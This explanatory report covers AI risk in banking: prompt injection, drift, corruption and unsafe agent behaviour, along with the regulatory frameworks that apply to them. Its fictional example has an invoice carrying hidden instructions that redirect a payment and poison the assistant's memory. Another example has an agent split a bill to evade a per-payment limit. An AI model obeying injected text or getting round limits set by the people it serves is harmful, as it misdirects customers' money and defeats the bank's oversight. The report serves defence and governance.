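# Prompt Injection, Model Drift, Model Corruption and Unsafe Agent Behaviour in Bank AI Systems

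## The AI systems banks run and the four ways they fail

Banks have long used statistical models to grant credit and catch fraud. They have recently added language models, which work with text, and agents, which can take steps on behalf of a customer or an employee. These systems can fail in four ways that passwords, firewalls and software patches do little to prevent. Hostile text can pass for an instruction (prompt injection). A model's performance can decline as conditions change (model drift). Someone can damage the model or the material it depends on (model corruption). An agent can take steps nobody authorised, with or without an attacker's help (unsafe agent behaviour).

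### Scoring models, assistants and agents

A scoring model takes a fixed list of facts and returns a number. For a loan, the facts might be income, existing debts and missed payments, and the number estimates the chance of default. For a card payment, they might be the amount, the hour, the device and the payee, and the bank's software holds any payment that scores above a threshold. The bank trains the model on past cases whose outcomes it knows. The model can't take a sentence as input, but its output often triggers other processes with no person in between. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on financial AI, describes chains in which a score automatically blocks a transaction or approves a loan and the model's outputs later return as its inputs. A small error in such a chain can spread far and persist. If a fraud model wrongly blocks one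 type of payment, for instance, the bank has few completed payments of that type from which to learn that they were harmless.

An assistant is a language model that answers questions using bank data. A customer might ask why their balance fell last week, or an employee might ask about the policy on dormant accounts. Software fetches the relevant records, and the model writes a reply. On its own, an assistant can only give a wrong answer or show information to the wrong person, but either is serious in a bank.

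An agent is a language model that uses tools to take several steps towards a goal without a person spelling out each one. A tool is a function the model can call, such as looking up a balance or preparing a payment. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how agents fail, uses a stricter definition, in which an agent receives a high-level goal, splits it into sub-tasks, acts through tools, observes the results and revises its plan, repeating this until it reaches the goal or a stopping condition. It must also act far more often than people check on it. This infrequent checking is the part of the definition that matters most for a bank, because a mistake can lead to several completed actions before anyone looks. In an everyday case from PYMNTS's *Banks Put AI Agents Through Performance Reviews* (2026), a fund manager in Hong Kong emails the US bank BNY at 2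 a.m. New York time about a transfer that has not settled, and an agent can read the message and pull the records.

An agent differs from an assistant in its power to act, and the sophistication of the model has little to do with the distinction. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, notes in its framework for bank examiners that a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts (OCC, 2026). The OCC now uses "super intelligence" (SI) for what is generally called AI, without implying superhuman ability.

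### How a language model turns context into text and tool calls

A language model is trained on large amounts of text. Given some text, it generates more text and, on request, calls to other software. It generates one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. The model uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then the software running the model picks one, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats. The model computes these probabilities using billions of internal numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the predictions fit the training text. Developers then train the model further on examples of good replies, so that the most likely continuation of a question is a useful answer.

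The model's context is everything it reads before it answers: the operator's instructions, the user's question and any retrieved data. A bank assistant's context might hold two pages of rules from the bank, the conversation so far, last month's transactions and the text of a PDF.

The model also calls tools by writing text. The developers describe each tool in the context, with its name, its purpose and the details it needs. When a call fits, the model writes a short structured passage that names the tool and fills in the details, such as the payee, account number and amount. Ordinary software around the model recognises the passage, runs the function and puts the result back into the context, and the model continues from there. The model never operates the payment system directly, because a program written by somebody at the bank turns its text into a payment order. That program can reject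 a request, so it is the natural place for firm limits.

The context has no firm divisions. Developers mark which part came from the bank, which from the user and which from a document, and they train models to give the bank's part more weight. This training produces a strong tendency but no guarantee. According to Syed and colleagues, current models do not reliably separate trusted instructions from untrusted text in their context, and the problem is worse for agents because their normal work includes reading emails, web pages and database records. Well-written banking software treats the reference line of a payment only as data, whereas a language model processes it in the same stream of text as its instructions.

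### A payments assistant as the running example

A fictional retail bank has a payments assistant in its mobile app. The assistant reads the customer's transactions and any invoices the customer uploads. It answers questions about them ("have I paid the plumber yet?") and can prepare payments of up to €500, which the customer approves with a tap. The assistant is a simple agent because it can carry out several steps from one request: look up a payee, read an invoice, compare it with past payments and fill in a payment order. An older scoring model checks every outgoing payment for fraud.

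People outside the bank write most of the text this assistant reads. Tradespeople write the invoices, and anyone who sends the customer as little as a cent can write a payment reference.

### The four failures defined

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when the text comes from data the model reads rather than from its user. In the example, an invoice might contain an instruction to the model about where to send the money, which the customer never notices. The scoring model behind the assistant is immune to prompt injection because it has no context to inject into, but an attacker can still shape a payment so it scores as harmless.

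Model drift is a change over time in a model's performance or behaviour, caused by changes in the world, the data or the model version. A fraud model trained on card purchases gets worse as customers move to instant transfers. Language models drift too, often abruptly, when the supplier replaces the version. After an update, an assistant that used to ask which of two similar invoices the customer meant might choose one without asking.

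Model corruption is unauthorised or accidental damage to a model's training data, weights, stored memory or reference documents that changes its behaviour. An insider can corrupt the scoring model by relabelling fraudulent payments as genuine before the next retraining. An employee can corrupt the assistant by mistakenly loading last year's fee schedule into its document store, and customers who ask about fees will then get wrong answers until someone replaces the file.

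Unsafe agent behaviour is harmful or unauthorised action by an agent, whether or not an attacker caused it. Suppose the customer uploads a €900 invoice and asks the assistant to deal with it. The assistant prepares two payments of €450. Each is under the limit and the bill is settled, but the bank set the limit to stop the assistant handling sums like €900. Syed and colleagues give similar examples from outside banking, including an agent that deletes active files because their names match "old" and a loop that makes 10,000 unintended calls to another system. In November the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) noted that recent incidents had further illustrated how hard it is to align and control agents, both individually and in groups. It listed this among the developments that make cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat to financial stability.

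| Failure | Attacker needed? | What is altered | How fast harm appears | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Yes | The input: text in the model's context | Within one conversation, often in seconds | Perhaps nobody at the time; later the customer, or staff who read the logs |
| Model drift | No | The environment: the world, the data or the model version | Over weeks or months; overnight after a version change | Analysts who compare predictions with outcomes; customers wrongly blocked or refused |
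| Model corruption | No, an accident is enough | The model itself, or the data, memory and documents behind it | Often after a delay, at the next retraining or look-up, and then repeatedly | Engineers who compare files with an approved copy; few others |
| Unsafe agent behaviour | No | The action | At once, and again with each repetition | The customer or the payments team, once the transaction shows |

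The columns on attackers and on notice explain much of why security and model validation teams can each miss these failures. A security team looks for intruders, but three of the four failures can happen without one. A model validation team looks at average performance over many cases, which doesn't reveal a single invoice containing injected instructions.

### How the failures combine

One failure often makes another possible. Suppose an attacker gets a doctored €380 invoice to a customer who is expecting a plumber's bill. The customer uploads it and asks the assistant to pay. The software extracts the invoice's text, including the line meant for the model, and adds it to the model's context. The model then produces a call to the payment tool with the plumber's name and the attacker's account number. The program around the model confirms that the customer has logged in, the amount is under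 €500 and the account exists. The customer sees a familiar name and the expected sum, and approves the payment.

The prompt injection happened at the input and the unsafe behaviour at the action, and every conventional check in between worked as designed. Invoice fraud is much older than language models, and a careless customer could have copied a false account number by hand. This version might catch even a careful customer, because the printed invoice can show the plumber's real account while the text for the model gives a different one. If the bank had allowed the assistant to send small payments without a tap, the money could have left without any human approving it. A bank can still prevent the loss at either the input or the action. A model that ignored the injected line would have prepared the correct payment, and a rule that the assistant may pay only accounts the customer has paid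 before would have blocked the transfer to the false account.

The damage can also outlast the conversation. If the assistant stores the false account number in its memory as the plumber's, the injection has caused corruption, and next month's genuine invoice leads to another payment to the attacker. Drift can also undo protection the bank has tested, because the next model version may not resist injections that the tested version did.

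Corruption and drift can be hard to tell apart. In the studies that Zeng and colleagues review, attackers gradually shift the boundary between "fraud" and "genuine" by feeding manipulated examples into successive rounds of retraining, and manipulation under realistic financial constraints can cause long-run drift without triggering an immediate alarm. An analyst watching a monthly accuracy chart may mistake such an attack for changing customer habits.

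### Attacks on a bank's AI and attacks that use AI

Criminals also use AI, and discussions of "AI risk in banking" often fail to separate that problem from weaknesses in the bank's own systems. *When machines attack* (Yong, 2026), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, reports that the most advanced models can find critical vulnerabilities, write working exploits and carry out multi-step operations, so a sophisticated attack takes less expertise, time and money. The OCC's *Semiannual Risk Perspective* (2026) also warns of faster attacks and more persuasive scams, and recommends multifactor authentication and timely patching.

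Those measures are sound, but they would not have helped with the plumber's invoice, because the customer was who they claimed to be and the software had no bug to patch. Zeng and colleagues observe that attackers on financial AI often work through legitimate channels and exploit how models learn and compute, whereas ordinary intruders exploit faulty code. Criminals' use of AI is a separate problem, since it threatens even banks that have no AI, while a bank with an AI assistant can lose money to someone using only a text editor. The two problems sometimes overlap, for example when a fraudster uses a deepfake to get past an automated identity check.

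### How far banks had gone by late 2026

The European Banking Authority's *Nearly all EU banks use AI, tokenisation is gaining momentum* (2026) reports that 99% of banks in the EU and the wider European Economic Area use AI of some kind, up 26 percentage points since 2023. Such broad figures give little information about which systems banks run or how those systems fail. Nearly nine in ten significant (larger) euro area banks use generative AI, which includes language models, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026). The same article reports a speech in which Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank, said that most current uses involve limited autonomy, though agents are beginning to take on more discretion.

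Counts of agents vary more. PYMNTS's *51% of Banks Piloting AI Agents to Boost Productivity* (2026) gives its figure in the headline. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 52% of financial firms are experimenting with agentic AI, according to Retail Banker International. A pilot or experiment may involve only a few staff and no customer money.

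The most detailed numbers come from the UK, in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey it ran with the Financial Conduct Authority, the conduct regulator. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 banks, insurers and investment firms replied, and 105 of them answered the detailed questions on agents. Of those 105, 80% used agents and another 14% planned to within a year. Agents supported human decisions at 80% of the 105 firms, while 46% had systems that carry out actions within predefined rules and 22% had agents that need a person's approval for certain actions. Only 2% had agents that start and complete actions with little real-time human involvement.

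Under the strict definition in Syed and colleagues, a system that only advises a human is hardly an agent, so the 80% figure probably overstates how many firms use agents, and the 46% figure better reflects how many let them act. Firms used most agents for office productivity and writing code. About 16% of firms used them for automated communication with customers, or 34% including plans for the coming year. The figure for trades, payments and decisions about customers' outcomes was at most 9%, also including plans. The fictional payments assistant is therefore slightly ahead of common practice.

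Reports about individual banks are consistent with this. Anthropic says the ten largest banks in the Fortune 500 use its Claude models, and Barclays runs 120,000 client emails a day through Claude, according to PYMNTS's *Barclays, Citadel and BNY Put Anthropic’s Claude to Work* (2026). Claude therefore receives a large amount of text from outside the bank, whatever it does with it. JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs do not let AI decide trades on its own, according to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. In the spring, the OCC similarly saw US national banks taking a "measured approach", using mostly productivity and customer-service tools and keeping people accountable for the results.

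Even the modest numbers are uncertain. *An agentic bank?* (Alexander and Xiao, 2026) points out that the industry has no clear definition of what it is counting and no good way to measure the return, and advises caution. The UK figures are self-reported, and the two regulators present them as evidence about the participating firms, not the whole sector.

Firms reporting on themselves would also tend to overstate their controls, which makes their answers on oversight more striking. DIGIT reports that 94% of the full respondents had a firm-wide AI policy, set of principles or standard, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and around half reported tests for data leakage or periodic reviews of their systems. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems that firms rated highly material. According to 凤凰网, just 24% of firms said they understood such third-party systems in depth, and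 81% relied mainly on the supplier's own assurances.

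## What existing cyber and model-risk frameworks cover and miss

Banks already control their technology through cybersecurity frameworks, which deal with intruders and outages, and model risk management, in which they list, validate and monitor the models they rely on. Both took shape before language models, and much of each still works on a system like the payments assistant. The parts that fail rely on assumptions about software that are no longer true.

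### What the cyber frameworks take for granted

Three frameworks shape much of the security work in banks. The Cybersecurity Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a voluntary list of outcomes under six headings: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a US bank regulator, aligned its cybersecurity examination procedures with the framework, according to *OCC releases Cybersecurity Supervision Work Program* (2023), a notice from the community bankers' trade group ICBA. The Cyber Risk Institute, a non-profit backed by the financial industry, publishes a Profile that turns the NIST outcomes into statements against which a bank can assess itself. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is binding law, and since January 2025 it has required financial firms to manage technology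 risk, report major incidents, test their systems and oversee their suppliers.

All three use general terms and do not set out a theory of how software behaves. Assumptions about that behaviour come from the ordinary controls that security teams use to comply.

Security teams expect software to keep instructions apart from data. Attackers have long typed database commands into web forms, hoping the database would run them. The standard defence is to send the application's command and the customer's entry to the database separately, so that the database never runs the entry.

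Cyber frameworks are also designed for flaws that can be patched. Somebody finds the faulty code, the supplier corrects it, the bank installs the correction and a scan confirms that the flaw is gone.

The misuse that security teams are used to seeing looks like unauthorised access, such as a stolen password, a login from an unusual country, or a program opening files it isn't authorised to open. Most monitoring tools detect signs of this kind.

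Finally, these frameworks are built on the assumption that a system that has passed its tests will keep behaving the same way until someone changes it. DORA requires firms to test the systems behind critical or important functions at least once a year. Firms that supervisors select must also run tests that imitate real attackers, normally every three years. Those intervals suit software that stays the same between tests.

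### How the four failures get past these controls

Developers cannot prevent prompt injection by separating instructions from data, as they can with a database, because a document such as an invoice reaches the model by the same route as its instructions. Patching is also unreliable. When a bank learns of a wording that works, developers can train the model to resist it, but this only makes the model less likely to follow it, and a different wording or another language may still succeed. A filter that blocks known attack strings has the same problem, because an injected instruction can be an ordinary, polite sentence.

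Payment controls, such as a rule against new payees, remain useful. Euro-area banks must also check whether the payee's name matches the account before a customer sends a transfer. Lawmakers had older frauds in mind when they required this check, but it would probably have flagged the mismatch between the plumber's name and the attacker's account. It would not have helped if the attacker had used the hidden line to request the customer's transaction history instead of money.

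Model drift means that a system may no longer perform as it did when the bank tested it. Banks review and retest software through change control, which starts when someone proposes a change. A shift in customer behaviour, such as a move from cards to instant transfers, does not trigger that process. If a supplier replaces the language model behind an unchanged connection, the bank's own code stays the same and its change records may be blank. Security monitoring is little help, since the servers are running and every login is genuine. Supplier management is more useful. A contract can require notice of a new version and time to test it, and the register of technology contracts that DORA requires at least gives the bank a list of suppliers to ask about model changes.

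Model corruption is the closest of the four to ordinary security work. Access controls, backups and checksums (short codes that change if a file changes) help to protect weights and reference documents, but they fail when someone does the damage through permitted access. The insider who relabels fraudulent payments has permission to edit labels, and a fraudster who makes small, odd payments to influence the next fraud model is using an account much as any customer would. A checksum can prove that nobody altered the training file after the bank sealed it, but not that the records were free of manipulation when they went in. A corrupted model is also harder to repair than a corrupted document. An engineer can replace a wrong fee schedule in minutes, whereas a model trained on bad examples has no faulty line to correct, so the team has to restore an earlier version, or find the bad records and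 train again.

An AI agent can misuse a bank's systems without any unauthorised access. When the assistant gets around the €500 limit per payment by splitting a €900 bill into two payments of €450, it uses valid credentials and an approved tool on the right customer's account, so the access log shows two ordinary payments. Banks have long had good controls against employees who do this, such as requiring a second signature or limiting the daily total. A daily limit of €500, instead of a limit per payment, would have stopped the split.

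The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, also points firms that deploy agents towards established controls: sandboxing (running the agent in a closed-off environment), least privilege, anomaly monitoring, input and output validation, and audit logs. But it describes defence against prompt injection and memory poisoning, a form of model corruption, as ongoing work for developers. The Forum's members build the models, so this admission goes against their own interest and deserves some weight. A bank can therefore already limit what an agent can do, but it should not count on the model to recognise every hostile instruction.

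The weakness arguably lies in the evidence banks usually collect to show compliance with cyber frameworks, not in the frameworks' wording. NIST's framework calls for least privilege and separation of duties in language that suits an agent as well as an employee. But access logs, patch reports and last year's penetration test could all have looked perfect on the day the plumber's money was misdirected.

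Incident-reporting rules are also hard to apply to model drift. Under DORA, a technology incident is an unplanned event that compromises the security of network and information systems and harms data or services. This definition easily covers a stolen password, but it fits poorly when a fraud model slowly begins to miss more fraud without a breach or outage. Two banks could reasonably disagree on whether that is an incident.

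### Model risk management after SR 26-2

Model risk management addresses a different risk, that a model may be wrong even when nobody interferes with it. For fifteen years the main US guidance was SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued jointly in 2011. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises banks, adopted it in 2017. On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

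SR 26-2 defines a model as any complex method that draws on statistical, economic or financial theory to produce numerical estimates from data. It assesses a model's risk by its inherent risk and its materiality. Inherent risk grows with the model's complexity and with the number and importance of its assumptions. Materiality depends on how much of the bank's business relies on the output and for what purpose. A model that affects a large loan portfolio therefore deserves closer scrutiny than an equally complex one that the bank relies on for little.

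In validation, reviewers assess whether the model's design makes sense, compare its outputs with what later happened, and keep monitoring it in use. The reviewers need expertise, independence and enough standing in the bank to force changes, a combination the agencies call "effective challenge". This fits a fraud-scoring model well because each score is a prediction, and the bank can count the mistakes once it finds out which payments were fraudulent.

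In footnote 3, however, the agencies exclude generative and agentic AI from the guidance because the technology is "novel and rapidly evolving". They add that a bank should use its own risk management and governance practices to determine the right controls for any tool the guidance does not cover.

Under this exclusion, the guidance covers the scoring model that checks the assistant's payments but not the language model. It probably doesn't cover the program that turns the language model's text into payment orders either, because the agencies also exclude deterministic, rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. A validation team that kept strictly to SR 26-2 would therefore examine only the scoring model, and would skip the language model that read the hidden line and the program that accepted the false account. The exclusion for rule-based software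 would probably also apply to the OCC's own example of a risky system, the simple rules-based agent that can start transactions.

A bank may choose to apply the principles of SR 26-2 to its language models anyway. They help unevenly:

- **Model drift.** This is the failure that validators know best, and ongoing monitoring exists to find it. The difficulty is in measuring it. No later event reveals whether the assistant explained a fall in the balance correctly, so someone has to grade a sample of answers.
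- **Model corruption.** Validators assess the quality of the data used in development. An assistant's memory and document store keep changing after that review, and a list of models may not include them.
- **Prompt injection.** A high average score on ordinary cases is no defence against an attacker who looks for the one input that fails.
- **Unsafe agent behaviour.** The agencies describe model risk as harm that may result from decisions based on a model's output. With an agent, there may be no separate decision between the output and the harm.

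Two passages of SR 26-2 are worth applying even to the systems it excludes. The agencies warn that a sound and accurate model can still carry high risk if people misapply it, as when an assistant is given a tool it doesn't need. They also say the principles apply to a supplier's model even when the supplier keeps the code, data or method secret, so banks should validate such products and monitor how they perform. In the UK survey, by contrast, most firms relied mainly on their suppliers' assurances.

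SR 26-2 has limited force even for the models it covers. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they state that non-compliance will not lead to supervisory criticism (the formal findings examiners issue when they want a bank to fix something). The agencies can still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor model risk management.

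The agencies also planned to seek public comment on the AI that the guidance left out. The OCC bulletin accompanying the guidance, *Model Risk Management* (2026), said they would issue a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. Such requests often precede new guidance. In May, the law firm Goodwin still expected guidance to come, in *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026). As of early December, nearly eight months after the bulletin, the request does not appear to have been issued. A separate consultation on third-party risk management was open in November, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026). It matters to banks that rent their models, but it covers suppliers of every kind.

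### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC acted first and on its own, issuing Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026), on 4 November 2026 with a framework for examiners reviewing banks' use of AI. The framework mainly covers generative and agentic systems, which footnote 3 excludes from SR 26-2.

The term "super intelligence" (SI) comes from an executive order that the Federal Register published on 2 October. The OCC defines it as the technologies that US law previously called artificial intelligence, plus their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The second part is too vague to help an examiner decide whether a given program counts, so in practice the older legal definition still determines that. Anyone searching for US guidance now has to try both terms.

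The OCC's framework creates no obligations for banks. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), it is a resource for examiners and contains no enforceable standards, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that it still shows banks what examiners may consider, so a bank that prepares for an examination without reading it would be taking an unnecessary risk. The OCC also discloses that it prepared the document with the help of SI and that a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

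The OCC sorts sixteen components, each an area of control, into six pillars. Two components, human oversight and cybersecurity, belong to two pillars each.

| Pillar | What examiners consider | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Which actions the system may take | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | What follows if an output or action is unfit for its purpose | Risk classification and criticality assessment |
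| Control | What may prevent unauthorised, inappropriate or unsafe actions | Human oversight; cybersecurity; data governance; model risk management; compliance; privacy |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who answers for it | Human oversight; governance and accountability; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency |
| Resilience | Whether the bank can contain a failure and recover while critical work continues | Operational resilience; cybersecurity |
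| Assurance | What evidence shows that the controls still work | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge |

None of the four failures has its own component in the framework. An examiner worried about prompt injection would have to draw on several components, including permitted use, cybersecurity and testing. The framework also has a summary table that pairs each component with an example of an SI-specific risk, and an illustrative method for sorting systems into risk tiers.

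Under the component on purpose, as Morrison Foerster summarise it, a bank may write down what a system is and is not for, who or what may use it, which data it may read, which actions it can take, and when a person must review or suspend it. Anyone writing this document carefully for the payments assistant would have to decide whether the €500 limit applies to each payment or to each bill. If the bank had decided that beforehand, its engineers could have written a rule against splitting the €900 invoice.

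The OCC distinguishes two forms of human oversight. With a human in the loop, a person approves an output or action before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, a person watches the system and has the authority and practical ability to step in. The customer's tap to approve a payment is a weak human-in-the-loop check, because the customer relies on what the screen shows and can't see what the model read.

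In the cybersecurity component, the OCC extends familiar controls to the whole life of an AI system. These include controlling who can log in and what they can reach, protecting data and models from tampering, building software securely, watching for attacks, and restoring systems afterwards. Examiners may also treat the breadth of an agent's permissions and tools as part of the attack surface, meaning all the points at which an attacker could do harm. This differs from looking for unauthorised access. If the bank gave the payments assistant a tool for reading the customer's email, the attack surface would grow even though the tool had no bug and the assistant was authorised to use it. A security team that takes this approach has a reason to remove tools the assistant rarely needs.

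Other components deal with weaknesses in model risk management. The OCC suggests adapting validation to systems that change quickly, that may answer the same question differently on different days, or that a supplier updates continuously. Monitoring may cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance, which is the right approach when one invoice among thousands has been doctored. Data governance may extend to material the system produces, such as logs and stored outputs, where corruption can persist.

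Nearly all of these points are worded with "may" or "could". Such permissive wording suits a document that has to serve both small community banks and the largest banks in the country, but it doesn't give banks a clear minimum to meet. A bank learns that permissions are part of the attack surface, but must work out for itself how many are too many.

*State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and that their umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers for AI examinations in September. That playbook may matter more than either federal document to a small state-chartered bank that is below the $30 billion mark and outside the OCC's remit. Regulators had begun to ask about AI during routine examinations before any of this material came out, as PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry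 Use of AI* (2026) reported in June, citing Reuters.

### Add-ons to the older frameworks

In February 2026 the US Treasury released the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, which the Cyber Risk Institute had developed with the industry. It adapts NIST's general AI risk framework to finance and contains 230 control objectives. A firm assesses how far it has adopted AI to determine which objectives apply, so a bank with one internal assistant has fewer to meet than a bank with agents in its payment systems.

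NIST's December 2025 preliminary draft of a Cybersecurity Framework profile for AI relates AI to the outcomes that security teams already use. It covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting criminal attacks that use AI. Only the first directly concerns the payments assistant, so a bank could do a great deal of work on the other two and leave the assistant as exposed as before.

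The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, published a report on monitoring AI adoption in October 2025. The report deals largely with what authorities can measure, in particular the financial sector's dependence on a small number of suppliers. This is useful for identifying a model whose failure would affect many banks at once, but the report offers little that an engineer could apply to securing a single assistant.

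For that engineer, the Treasury-backed framework is the most practical starting point of the three, and NIST's draft is a good way to explain the work to a security team. Both are voluntary. As with any list of objectives, a bank can use them to confirm that it has a defence against prompt injection, but it needs separate tests to find out how often the defence fails.

### Whether there is a gap

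Readers of the same guidance disagree about whether it leaves a gap. The OCC instructs examiners not to treat SI as a separate risk category, and banks need not define a separate appetite for SI risk, although a board may choose to. The OCC reasons that SI can introduce, amplify or modify risks that banks already manage, such as operational, compliance and credit risk. There is a good practical case for this. A customer who loses €380 to a doctored invoice has suffered a fraud, and the bank already has staff who handle fraud. A new category could encourage those staff to leave the matter to an AI team that knows less about payments.

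Others share much of this view. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, accepts that recent federal guidance stopped short of rules but argues that examiners already have tools to make sure these systems operate safely. The Consumer Bankers Association (2025), a trade group, wrote in October 2025 that the principles in existing guidance on model risk and third parties should apply to AI. It complained that agencies interpreted the guidance inconsistently and asked them to clarify how it applied. Six months later the agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from the model-risk guidance. This ended the argument over interpretation but did not give banks the clarity they wanted.

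Critics say the exclusion leaves a gap. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that SR 26-2 leaves open who governs what comes next. It proposes testing whether a bank could name, without making a phone call, the individual accountable for every AI agent in its critical processes. A committee or department does not count. It recommends that existing functions, from procurement to internal audit, update their assumptions, which is close to the OCC's position. A second American Banker piece, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, interprets the exclusion as a response to the speed of change and argues that governance still applies, but it also describes a "governance gap" that every financial institution faces.

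The OCC is right about categories, but they only determine where a bank records a loss and do not help anyone discover how it happened. If the bank correctly files the plumber's case under payment fraud and refunds the customer, but nobody looks at what the assistant read, the same trick will work on the next customer. The security and model validation teams can truthfully report that there was no intrusion and that the language model is outside SR 26-2, respectively. The gap is therefore in ownership and evidence. A bank can close it without a new risk category by making a named person responsible for the whole assistant and testing for each failure directly.

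There is also an enforcement gap, which banks can't close. A bank that did nothing about prompt injection would breach neither SR 26-2 nor the OCC's framework. An examiner who objected would have to show that the bank had broken some other law or that its conduct was unsafe or unsound. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that in October the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to scrap recent policies that raise the threshold for supervisory criticism. The senator warned that the policies could obstruct the oversight needed as AI-enabled risks rise.

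The argument for waiting to issue a binding rule is that it could lock in a control that attackers soon learn to defeat, and the OCC plans to update its framework regularly as the technology changes. But a bank that deploys a customer-facing agent this winter will have to decide how much protection is enough before the agencies have asked their questions.

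## Mapping a system and setting its risk tier

How much protection a system needs depends on what it can do and who can influence it. A bank can't judge either without an accurate record of the AI systems it runs, so it starts by making one. It can then place each system in a risk tier, which determines how strict the system's controls should be.

### Building the inventory

The bank starts by listing every AI system it uses. Its existing model list is a poor substitute, because a list that follows the April model-risk guidance from the OCC (2026) includes the fraud-scoring model but not the payments assistant. Compliance Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Inventory Log* (2026), a template for banks, is broader and covers systems, models, tools and use cases.

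An AI inventory is more useful when each entry is a use case rather than a model. The same language model might draft letters for the legal department and run the payments assistant. If the bank listed the model only once, a reader couldn't tell that one of its uses can lead to a payment.

AI inside suppliers' products is the hardest to find. It may summarise conversations in call-centre software or power the search in a document system the bank bought years ago. Procurement records show which products the bank pays for, and network logs show which of the bank's programs send data to outside model providers. Neither will reveal a feature that runs entirely on the supplier's servers, so the bank also has to ask each supplier which features use AI, what they read and what they can do.

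Each entry then needs an owner. Morrison Foerster's summary of the OCC's framework mentions accountable executives, owners for individual use cases, and someone with authority to approve a system at important points, such as launch or a major change. The owner of the payments assistant should be able to switch off one of its tools without waiting for a committee to meet.

Next, the owner writes down what the system may and must not do. FINOS's *AI Governance Framework* (2026), a catalogue of AI risks for financial firms, gives the example of a customer-service system that offers investment advice although its licence covers only general account information. For the payments assistant, the statement of permitted use might read: "Answers questions about this customer's transactions. Prepares payments of up to €500 per bill. Does not split bills, give investment advice or use another customer's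 data." An engineer can turn most of this statement into rules, and a tester can check it.

### Tracing who can write to each data source

Banks already carefully track who can read customer data. With a language model, they also need to know who can write it, because any text in the context may influence what the model does. For each source, someone has to trace the text to the person who wrote it, not just to the system that stores it.

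| What the payments assistant reads | Where the bank keeps it | Who can write to it |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's instructions | Code repository | The assistant's developers |
| Customer's questions | App's conversation log | The customer, or anyone holding the unlocked phone |
| Uploaded invoices | Document store | Anyone who can get an invoice to the customer |
| Amounts and dates of past payments | Transaction database | The bank's own software, from genuine payments |
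| Payment references | Transaction database | Anyone who sends the customer money |
| Fee schedule and help pages | Document store | Bank staff with publishing rights |
| Saved notes about payees | Assistant's memory | The assistant, using text from any other row |

Outsiders can write text in the invoices and payment references, and that text can reach the assistant's memory. A saved note is no more trustworthy than the least trustworthy text that went into it. Logs, stored outputs and embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text and help software find related documents) also belong on the map if they return to the context later.

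A scoring model also needs a map, though a shorter one. Fraud analysts label past payments, and customers influence those labels when they report a fraud or fail to notice one. Anyone with an account can influence the payment data by making payments.

### Recording tools, versions and suppliers

The inventory should also list every tool the system can call, with its effects and whether the bank can reverse them. A payment order the assistant has prepared is easy to delete before the customer approves it. An instant transfer reaches the payee within seconds, and the bank may never recover the money. Looking up transactions changes no data, but if the results reach the wrong person, the bank cannot undo the disclosure.

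Reversal also depends on somebody noticing the mistake. An engineer can delete a false account number from the assistant's memory in a minute, but the number may stay there for months before anyone has a reason to look. It is therefore worth recording how long the bank has to reverse each effect and who would notice a problem.

The last items to record are the supplier, the exact model version and any settings the bank has chosen. The bank should also record whether the supplier can change the model without notice. Without these details, staff investigating an odd payment from March can't tell which model prepared it.

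### Using the FINOS catalogue

A finished map shows where a system is exposed, and a catalogue of known risks helps the bank work out what could go wrong there. Members of FINOS, the Fintech Open Source Foundation, wrote one such catalogue for firms that build or run generative AI, and released its third version on 26 October 2026. It groups risks as operational, security or regulatory, pairs them with mitigations, and links them to outside rules and standards, including the EU's AI Act, NIST's guidance and ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. A bank that answers to several regulators can use those links to avoid documenting the same control several times.

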